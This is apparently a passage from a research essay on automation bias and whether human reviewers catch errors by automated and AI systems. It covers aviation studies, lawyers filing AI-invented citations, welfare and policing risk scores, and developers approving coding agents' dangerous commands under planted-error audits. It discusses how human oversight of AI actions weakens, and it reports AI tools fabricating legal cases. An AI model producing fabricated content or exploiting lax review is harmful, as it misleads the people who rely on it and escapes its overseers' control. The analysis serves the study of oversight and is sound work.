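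Students gave about 11 more correct responses with the aid when it worked and about six fewer when it failed, so they did better with it overall. But if the errors it caused had been twice as harmful as the errors it prevented, they would have been better off without it.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds. This suggests that giving the responsibility back might help, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested that idea in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had earlier reported a benefit among people who felt accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis, cites the 2000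 study as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that most research on accountability concerns dealings between people.

Both kinds of accountability that helped in the 2000 study rewarded students for being right. A benefits officer whose manager asks only how many files are finished is accountable for speed, so there is no reason to expect the same improvement.

Skitka also tested whether working beside a colleague makes people more careful, using another 144 students who flew either alone or in pairs. The pairs did not do significantly better. Across both groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a real co-pilot has other duties, and each student may have counted on the other to watch the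 gauges.

Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no detectable effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the aid gave no prompt.

In a further experiment, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about which aircraft engine had failed, and told them how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. The distance to the nearest airport, which affected how dangerous a mistake would be, made no difference. The students in the simulator therefore probably followed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges. If they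 had looked but trusted the computer more, the students given the written scenario should have preferred the computer too.

### Why pilots did not respond to the experimenters

Professional pilots are closer to the people the objection is about. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable to the experimenters had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

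Students in a psychology experiment have little reason to care about a simulated gauge until they are told they will have to justify their decisions. Pilots already have a licence to protect and regular tests to pass, so hearing the same thing from a researcher does little to change how accountable they feel. If that explanation is right, the profession had not given every pilot the same norm, since some felt accountable and checked while others did neither.

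The evidence for this is weaker than the students' results. The researchers looked for the link with felt accountability after their planned comparison had found nothing, and pilots who check carefully may describe themselves as accountable because they know they check. The link does fit Wu and colleagues' finding that the freedom developers give agents depends more on the developer than on the kind of work.

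### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers have repeatedly filed briefs that cite cases an AI system invented. They should be a favourable case for the objection, because whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents, courts can fine or suspend that person, and looking up a case in a legal database takes a few minutes. The errors are not especially rare either, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research tools produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%.

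*From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a lawyer who kept citing invented cases after a judge had caught him. In his brief for a New York trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response also looked AI-generated and contained another false citation. After the court warned him, he cited yet another invented case. In February 2026 his client lost the lawsuit as a penalty, and in October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 of the other side's costs. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a second New York case in which invented citations appeared even in a brief arguing against sanctions.

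People with more standing than those lawyers, who may be unusually reckless, have made similar mistakes. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a blog post by the commentator Brinsa, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had to pay $2,500 over quotations that did not exist. His first correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases. Strong professional norms have not prevented such errors among judges, who face little legal liability. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), an appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge in October 2026. A law clerk had used AI to draft an order that cited a non-existent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people.

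The latest published count of hallucinations in legal filings is 2,334 cases worldwide, from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Robert (2026) interviewed him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025.

People representing themselves made most of these filings. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Lee (2026) attributes 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. Professional discipline may explain the difference, but people without lawyers may also use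 AI more often.

A count like this can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Vaquill found 361 American entries involving lawyers from January to early October 2026. If lawyers filed 50,000 AI-assisted documents in that time, about one in 140 led to an entry, but if they filed a million, only about one in 2,800 did. The 361 entries were 74% more than in all of 2025, but the rate would have fallen if lawyers' use of AI had grown by more than that.

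To calculate how often lawyers catch invented cases, we would need to know how many drafts contained such cases that a lawyer removed before filing, not just how many filings were AI-assisted. If lawyers had missed 361 such drafts, their detection rate would be 90% if they had corrected 3,249 others, but only 10% if they had corrected 40. The count of misses is also incomplete, since Charlotin includes only fakes that a court discussed, and some presumably pass unnoticed.

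Fewer invented citations now seem to reach the courts. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth, though Charlotin may still add to the recent figures. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. An opinion piece in Canada's National Magazine (2026) argued in the spring that no measure aimed at people in the legal system had slowed the growth in cases there. If Charlotin is right, lawyers file fewer fake citations because AI tools give them fewer, and they may be checking no more carefully than before.

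Penalties can only motivate people who think they might suffer them. Suppose checking 60 citations takes two hours and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. The median sum in the American orders that Vaquill counted is $3,000, so on financial grounds alone, the $600 check is worthwhile only if skipping it carries at least a 20% risk of such an order. If a long suspension would also cost the lawyer $300,000 in income, a 0.2% risk is enough. Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) reports that the court barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients before it for two years. But only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

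The cases show that personal liability does not guarantee that people will check, even when checking is easy. It is still unknown whether lawyers check more often than developers.

### When agreeing with the machine is safer

Liability may also encourage reviewers to approve. Physicians do feel liable. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians interviewed were concerned that doctors might rely on AI without thinking critically, which could amount to negligence. A physician quoted in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) used the title's words to describe prescribing. But a physician who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit has to consider the jury, which may be harder on a doctor who overruled the software.

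Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) ran an experiment on a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a physician who consulted an AI system on the dose of a drug for a patient with ovarian cancer. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

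Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
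| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the larger dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the larger dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

A physician who rejects an AI's standard advice also departs from normal practice, so the fairest comparison is between physicians who gave the same dose. In 2020, American participants rated physicians 1.2 points more favorably when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whichever dose it was. By 2023 the difference was only 0.4 points. The question was worded slightly differently, so public opinion may have changed less than these figures suggest, but the protection physicians get from agreeing with the AI may be shrinking. Among the German physicians, the AI's support made more difference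 for the unusual dose (0.8 points) than for the standard one (0.2).

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) illustrates the effect in radiology. It describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a stroke patient's brain bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Telling participants how often the AI wrongly gives the all-clear also helped the radiologist, reducing the share siding with the patient from a half to a third when both had missed the bleed.

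Suppose a doctor would lose a lawsuit 75% of the time after wrongly rejecting an AI's advice and 50% of the time after wrongly following it, with the same damages either way. If the doctor thinks the advice is wrong with probability p, rejecting it is legally safer only when 0.5p > 0.75(1 − p), or when p is above 60%. A doctor who thought only of the patient, and considered both mistakes equally harmful, would reject the advice whenever p was above 50%. A doctor who is 55% sure that the AI is wrong would therefore be legally safer following the advice, even though rejecting it would probably be better for the patient.

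Checking an AI's recommendation is useful mainly because it may lead the doctor to overrule it, so penalizing doctors for overruling the AI also gives them less reason to check. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, describes the incentive to agree in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Radiologists who disagree with an AI and turn out to be wrong can expect the disagreement to count against them. If they go along with a false alarm instead, the harm falls on the patient, who faces further tests and anxiety.

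The cases in these experiments were hypothetical, and participants judged them without hearing rival experts or arguing with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims settle before trial, although lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do. The experiments also did not measure whether doctors defer to AI because they fear liability. Premise 4 requires only that liability does not reliably favour the careful reviewer. If the reviewer never had the information to notice the error, liability only determines who takes the blame, and the reviewer becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

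### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some professional norms change what reviewers do rather than how much they are expected to care. For example, a radiologist can read a scan and record a conclusion before seeing the AI's result, so that any agreement with the AI reflects an independent judgment.

Reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result helps a radiologist in front of a jury. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read another version of the brain-bleed case, in which the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it. When the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The radiologist missed the bleed either way, so participants were rewarding the better procedure.

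There is less evidence that reading a case before seeing the AI's answer makes radiologists more accurate. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researchers expect reading first to reduce automation bias and so presumably improve diagnosis, but the mock-jury experiment did not test this. An article in AJMC (2026) explains that a test would require radiologists to interpret the same cases under different arrangements. There is some reason for caution, since Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experts sometimes gave up correct answers they had reached alone, and Yan's participants often approved actions they had ruled out in advance. An earlier judgement may protect people from automation bias only if they see it next to the AI's answer and have to explain any change.

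Software teams seldom work this way with agents. The developer usually reacts to what the agent proposes, even when the proposal is a plan for the whole task. The nearest equivalent is writing the tests before asking the agent for the code, which commits the developer to a view of what the program should do.

### Second readers and written reasons

Code review gives software teams a second reader, but Gao and colleagues found that teammates often let AI-assisted changes through without comment. In Skitka's study, pairs of students also did no better than students working alone.

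A second reviewer helps most when they catch errors the first one misses. If each reviewer stops 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would stop about 25% (1 − 0.864²). If both missed the same commands, the second would add nothing. Each may also pay less attention because the other is there, which could leave the pair below 25% even if they tend to miss different commands.

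In court, opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check each other's citations because they gain from exposing a fake. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes an appeal in which one side cited two non-existent cases and the other side failed to notice. The judges said that this failure also gave them pause. The fakes supported a legal standard that nobody disputed, so the opponents had little reason to look them up. Even opposing lawyers seem to check most carefully what they want to dispute. In a bankruptcy case a few weeks later, the opposing lawyers did notice invented citations and told the other side.

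Requiring written reasons for every decision could reduce the difference in effort between approving a computer's output and rejecting it. In Claude Code, accepting a plan takes one choice, while sending it back involves telling the agent what to change. If an office asks for reasons only when an official overrides the computer, agreeing is faster. Asking for a sentence in both cases, such as which document in the file supports the decision, would remove that time saving, and officials would find it hard to write the sentence without opening the file.

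There is no direct evidence that having reviewers write down their reasons improves decisions, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does. One physician in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* worried that documenting why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation could affect their liability, and people with that worry may write whatever is safest. An AI system can also write the reasons. A New York lawyer technically complied with a judge's demand for an explanation by answering with text that seemed AI-generated. Software teams routinely describe what a change does, but an approval may consist of "looks good to me", as did some of the reviews that Duma and colleagues examined.

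### Audits with planted errors

An employer can measure reviewers' detection rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did, which requires far fewer items than waiting for real ones. If one item in a thousand is wrong, reviewers have to process about 50,000 items to encounter 50 real errors, and someone then has to find out which ones they missed. An employer who plants 50 errors knows immediately which ones reviewers missed. If they catch 25, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 36% and 64%.

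Planted errors also make accountability more immediate. A lawyer who never checks citations may get away with it for years, but a benefits officer who meets one planted error each working day will meet about 20 in a month. An officer who stops 80% of them should catch about 16, and one who stops 13.6% should catch about three. The manager can talk to the second officer before any family has lost its income. Because the manager can measure the accuracy of people's decisions, they can also be held accountable for it, as in the 2000 study.

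The evidence that audits improve detection comes mostly from the visual-search experiments with extra targets. Skitka's training result also supports this, since students followed fewer wrong instructions once they had learned about typical errors. But the training did not help them notice events that the aid did not flag. An audit that plants only wrong recommendations might also fail to help reviewers notice such omissions, so it should remove some correct warnings too.

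Software teams already plant errors, usually to test their software. In mutation testing, a program inserts small bugs into the code to see whether the automated tests catch them. Planting errors to test the people who approve an agent's commands would also be fairly easy, as Anthropic's experiment showed. It would be harder in a hospital, where someone would have to withdraw each false recommendation before a nurse or pharmacist acted on it, and a planted error that nobody caught could injure a patient.

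## What reviewers do in high-stakes deployments

According to premise 3, reviewers in high-stakes deployments work under the same conditions as developers, with many requests, rare errors, content that is hard to check, and pressure to proceed. If the argument is right, they should also accept nearly everything an automated system recommends, but only some of them do.

| Decision | Reviewer | Time per case | Recommendations changed |
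|---|---|---|---|
| How much protection to give a woman who reports domestic violence (Spain) | Police officer | A couple of hours, including the interview | About 5% |
| What help to offer an unemployed person (Poland) | Job centre clerk | – | 0.6% |
| Whether to refuse a medical claim (Cigna, US) | Company doctor | 1.2 seconds on average | – |
| Whether to treat a man as a military target (Gaza) | Intelligence officer | About 20 seconds | – |
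| Whether to investigate a report of child neglect (Allegheny County, US) | Hotline screener | 25 to 35 minutes | 34% of high-risk flags |
| Whether to release a defendant before trial (a US city) | Judge | – | 12% of advice to release, 54% of advice to detain |

As with permission prompts, these percentages mean little unless we know how often the recommendations were wrong. The cases are also not a fair sample, because journalists and campaigners look for systems that have failed, and researchers could study the child welfare hotline closely only because the county disclosed a fault in its own software.

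### Domestic violence scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, a police officer asks her a list of questions and enters the answers into a program called VioGén. The program rates the risk of another attack on a five-step scale from negligible to extreme, and the rating determines whether she gets occasional phone calls, regular patrols or a round-the-clock guard. Officers can overrule the rating, but officials told the New York Times for a 2024 investigation that the police accept it about 95% of the time.

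The process takes at least a couple of hours, according to *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020), so officers do not seem to be clicking through these cases in seconds. But many officers are short of time. Some are responsible for more than 100 women each, and about 20 new cases arrive every day in the province of Seville. Few have specialist training. In 2017, the Guardia Civil, one of the two national forces, had 654 officers in its teams for women and children, far fewer than one per station.

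The best-known evidence of missed errors comes from judicial reviews of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. It had rated 55 of them (56%) as being at negligible or low risk, but about 83% of all active cases have one of those two ratings. If that share also held in the years of the killings, women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with lower ones, even though they got more protection. The ratings therefore give officers real information about risk.

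We also can't tell from the 55 killings how many mistakes the police could have caught, because a rating is a forecast. Of the women whom VioGén rated as low risk, 14% later reported further harm, but a low rating may correctly imply a risk of about 14%. A reviewer can in principle see the error in the text of a dangerous command, but an officer who checks a forecast carefully may find nothing wrong with it, and the attack may still happen.

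Reviewers sometimes accepted a rating when they could have found evidence against it. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack while neighbours heard her screams. VioGén rated her risk as low and the police accepted the rating. Her neighbours told the Times that nobody had interviewed them, and police noted in a report that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The interview that produced the answers was as much a weak point as the officer's acceptance of the result.

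Judges are supposed to provide a second check, but they see the risk rating too. In 2016, a judge in Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and her family won a case against the state in 2020.

Spain's Interior Ministry defends the system. It points out that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women assessed since 2007 were later killed, that such rare events are hard to predict, and that some of the killings happened more than a year after the assessment or involved a different partner. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15%, though this doesn't separate the software's effect from that of the patrols, shelters and laws that came with it. The ministry has been less open to outside checks. According to *The External Audit of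 the VioGén System* (2022), the consultancy Eticas offered a free, confidential audit, got no result, and then carried out an audit from outside.

In January 2025 the government announced a new version, VioGén 2. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, that officers must enter more information, and that agencies can share information more easily. Officials said they had planned the update long before. These changes may well make the ratings more accurate, but they do less to help officers notice a wrong rating, and the longer form may leave officers less time to think about the result.

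### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Polish job centres accepted even more of what their software recommended. From 2014, a scoring system used 24 pieces of information to sort each unemployed person into one of three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The third group, about 30% of them, got very little. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks changed just under one result in 100. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, puts the acceptance rate more exactly at 99.4%.

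Staff changed six profiles in every 1,000, so they corrected at most six mistakes per 1,000. Nobody knows what share of the profiles was wrong, but if 50 in every 1,000 were, staff corrected at most 12% of the mistakes. Poland's audit office found the system ineffective. It also found it potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third group.

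This resembles the coding figures, but the cause was partly different. Delobelle and colleagues cite research showing that counsellors sometimes accepted a profile they knew was wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, likewise found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. Paying more attention could help a developer who approves a dangerous command without reading it, but it won't help a counsellor who already sees the mistake and lets it stand.

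*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the causes into four kinds: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. For example, the ministry called the system advisory but also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, which gave clerks little reason to disagree with the system. Clerks also lacked time to consider cases in detail. The system recorded each time they overruled it, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision, whereas accepting a bad profile carried no comparable risk.

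The 0.6% may also understate how much influence the staff had. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe clerks working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. In the interview, clerks had to match a person's free answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 set options. A clerk who disliked the likely result could choose another option, and the records would show an accepted profile. Spanish police officers also fill in the answers themselves, so they could do something similar.

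The staff's near-total acceptance did not show that they trusted the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have set out the data it used in an act of parliament, and the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Insurance denials and military targets

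Two cases come much closer to the reflexive clicking that people fear from users of coding agents. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes a program at the American insurer Cigna that checked medical claims against a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis. When a claimed test or treatment was not on the list for the patient's diagnosis, a company doctor signed the refusal, often as part of a batch. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

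Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have caught an error that required reading it. A company might like this arrangement because it saves labor. Reviewing 300,000 refusals takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is full-time work for nearly 80 doctors over the same two months.

Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, that it covered certain routine, low-cost services, and that nobody was denied care because patients had already received their treatment. The last point is fair, since an unexpected bill is less harmful than going without an operation. But it also means the harm fell on people who would have had to notice the mistake and appeal, which few patients do.

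The second case comes from the war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), in +972 Magazine, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

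If that account is accurate, confirming that a target was male could not have caught the most important kind of error, which was mistaking another man for a militant. The check would stop a strike on a woman whom the system had confused with a militant, but not on a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. An officer could perform it attentively every time and still approve nearly every mistaken target.

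The Israeli military disputed the account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't inspect the military's records, so the 20 seconds and the 10% remain unconfirmed claims by people with direct experience. Santoro assumes an urgent decision about a single vehicle when arguing that combat leaves too little time for review. The officers describe a long list of names, and pressure that came from the number of targets the software could produce.

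### Child welfare screeners who caught errors

The best evidence against extrapolating directly from coding to high-stakes decisions comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there take calls about possible neglect and decide whether a social worker should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that predicts, on a scale from 1 to 20, how likely the children are to enter foster care or be the subject of another call. When the predicted risk of foster care was 18 or higher, the screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

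The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong information, such as a count of zero for a family that had earlier contacts with the authorities. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could still see the correct records in another system. The fault accidentally created a test like the one Anthropic's vendor ran with planted commands, but with professional reviewers and real families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and examined what the screeners did in 11,802 cases.

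Screeners did not simply follow the score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when that score was too low, but only around 30% when it was right or too high. Later investigations supported their judgement. Of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, more than half then received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

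Screeners did less well with false alarms. They sent 66% of all cases with a high-risk flag for investigation, and 57% of those flagged wrongly, meaning that the tool would have given a lower score with the right data. The gap is some sign that screeners could tell wrong flags from right ones, but most wrong flags still led to an investigation. Some of those families may have needed one for other reasons. In a longer study with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) also found a slight automation bias where staff needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool.

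The screeners may have overridden the low scores without noticing that anything was wrong with them. A screener who has listened to the caller and read the family's history can decide that the children are at risk whatever the score is. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners kept access to the original records, had time to read them, and had learned to decide without a score. The order of the work may also have helped. Screeners saw the score only after they had entered everything they knew about the case (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*).

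A developer answering a permission prompt has few of these advantages, so the hotline differs from coding in the conditions that must be the same for premise 3 to hold. However, Spanish police also interview the victim before they see a rating, and they still accept 95% of ratings, so gathering the evidence oneself is apparently not enough to prevent a high acceptance rate.

One possible reason for the contrast is that reviewers find it easier to disagree with a machine when doing so reduces their agency's workload. A Spanish officer who raises a woman's rating commits an overstretched police force to more patrols, while an Allegheny screener who overrules a high-risk flag saves the county an investigation. Allegheny investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had staff for only that many, so overruling one flag would let them investigate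 another family instead.

Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, seem even less inclined to follow a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of staff discussing their cases. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. They explained disagreements by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past and had no information about its present circumstances. Their discussions were more like a hospital committee's than like someone approving a queue of prompts. The transcripts don't establish whether the workers or the scores were more often right.

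### Judges who overrule too much

American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial often get a risk score and a recommendation, but many don't rubber-stamp the recommendation. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that judges in one city overruled 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

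Judges' discretion did not improve decisions on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with the algorithm at the same level of leniency. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for instance, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the people released by lenient judges give an idea of how similar people jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

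The share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, but they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and gave too much weight to weak predictors such as an out-of-state address. After hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges also became more likely to jail the low-risk people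 who came before them next.

These judges were attentive, yet most of their corrections did harm. A hospital or agency that responded to fears of rubber-stamping by demanding more overrides could get the same result. Good oversight depends on reviewers overruling wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The hotline screeners did this better than most of the judges, although they overruled fewer flags than the judges overruled recommendations to detain.

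A judge can agree with a tool without being influenced by it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which judges who received a widely used pretrial assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which giving judges the same assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Judges who followed the recommendation may therefore often have made the same decision without it. Nobody has run such a comparison for VioGén's 95%, so we can't tell how many of those ratings matched the officer's own opinion.

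Recommendations do sometimes change what judges do. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the advice changed the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who releases someone on official advice is easier to defend if things go wrong. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors would also make them more likely to follow recommendations.

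Judges' discretion can also affect some groups more than others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored advice to be lenient more often when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. In Virginia, by contrast, judges spared many young people the longer sentences implied by a sentencing tool that rated them as high-risk. Fogliato and colleagues found that the hotline screeners' decisions produced much smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

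### Scores and language models

None of these tools is a language model. VioGén and the Polish system add up weighted answers to a questionnaire, the American risk scores come from statistics on past cases, and Cigna's program checks one list against another. Lavender reportedly used machine learning to look for people who resembled known militants, but it too produced a rating.

A reviewer who gets only a score still needs the original file for the details of the case. But a language model can summarise the file, recommend a decision and write the reasons for it, and the reviewer may then read only the summary. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a version of this problem. The screeners they studied saw a score without the facts behind it. If the tool had listed those facts, the screeners might have spotted the fault at once, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records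 that showed it was wrong.

Lawyers who file invented citations already work with this kind of output. Spanish police could end up in a similar position, because officials are exploring an AI addition to VioGén that would gather data from different sources. This might help a woman who is too frightened to tell the police everything. But officers might also stop looking at those sources themselves, and so have less to compare the rating with.

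Experience with older tools is therefore reasonable evidence of how supervisors, workloads and the fear of blame affect reviewers, since none of these depends on how the software works. It is weaker evidence of how often people will notice a mistake in a fluent paragraph.

### Decline or a low start

A low override rate is evidence of erosion only if reviewers used to catch more errors. To show that, a study would have to follow the same reviewers, or at least the same office, and compare how many wrong recommendations they caught in the first year and in later years.

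In Poland, oversight was weak from the start. The system began in 2014, and Delobelle and colleagues take the 99.4% figure from a report published in October 2015, so clerks had little time to lose good habits. Weak oversight at Cigna need not reflect a decline either, because doctors who sign refusals in batches cannot be expected to have read them.

The evidence from Spain is less clear. Police officials told the Times that officers were sceptical of VioGén when it arrived in 2007 and that it later became a routine part of their work. This sounds like erosion, but Eticas traces the 95% acceptance figure to a 2014 study, and no comparable figure exists for the first years. Officials still gave about 95% in 2024, so either the police have accepted ratings at the same rate for a decade or officials were repeating the old number. Active cases rose from about 61,000 in January 2020 to more than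 100,000 in November 2024. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the ratings less when they have more work, but acceptance was already at 95%, so it had little room to rise.

The account of Lavender describes a very fast decline in oversight. Officers said that the army at first used the system only as one aid among several. About two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90% of them correct, the army allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. If this is true, oversight fell because commanders changed the rules, and it would have fallen even if no officer had become bored or careless. Anthropic made a similar change when it stopped asking users about most actions, although it replaced the users' review with an automated check.

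American judges moved in the opposite direction. In Virginia, risk scores influenced sentences, but judges appeared to use them less over time, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which uses data on more than a million criminal cases, found that practice changed significantly at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool.

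Judges in these courts evidently had a strong habit of deciding without a machine. They had years of practice at it, a great deal of independence and no supervisor to question each departure from the tool's recommendation. Developers, by contrast, formed their habit of approving prompts while using the agents. A new tool may therefore erode oversight less among experienced professionals than among people who have never done the work without it.

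The child welfare hotline provides a partial test of this idea. Cheng and Chouldechova studied 76 screeners from December 2016 to the end of 2019. Eleven were senior staff who had worked there before the tool arrived, 16 had joined afterwards, and 49 were temporary. The newer staff's decisions followed the scores more closely than the senior staff's did. An office can therefore come to rely more on its software as newer staff replace senior staff, even if no individual changes how they work.

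However, Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners made up for the wrong scores. Newer staff followed the tool more closely but seemed to do about as well when it failed. This is mildly reassuring, though they could have missed a small difference. The newer screeners also worked beside colleagues who had learned the job without the tool and who still handled 41% of the cases. The result could be different in an office where nobody has worked without the tool.

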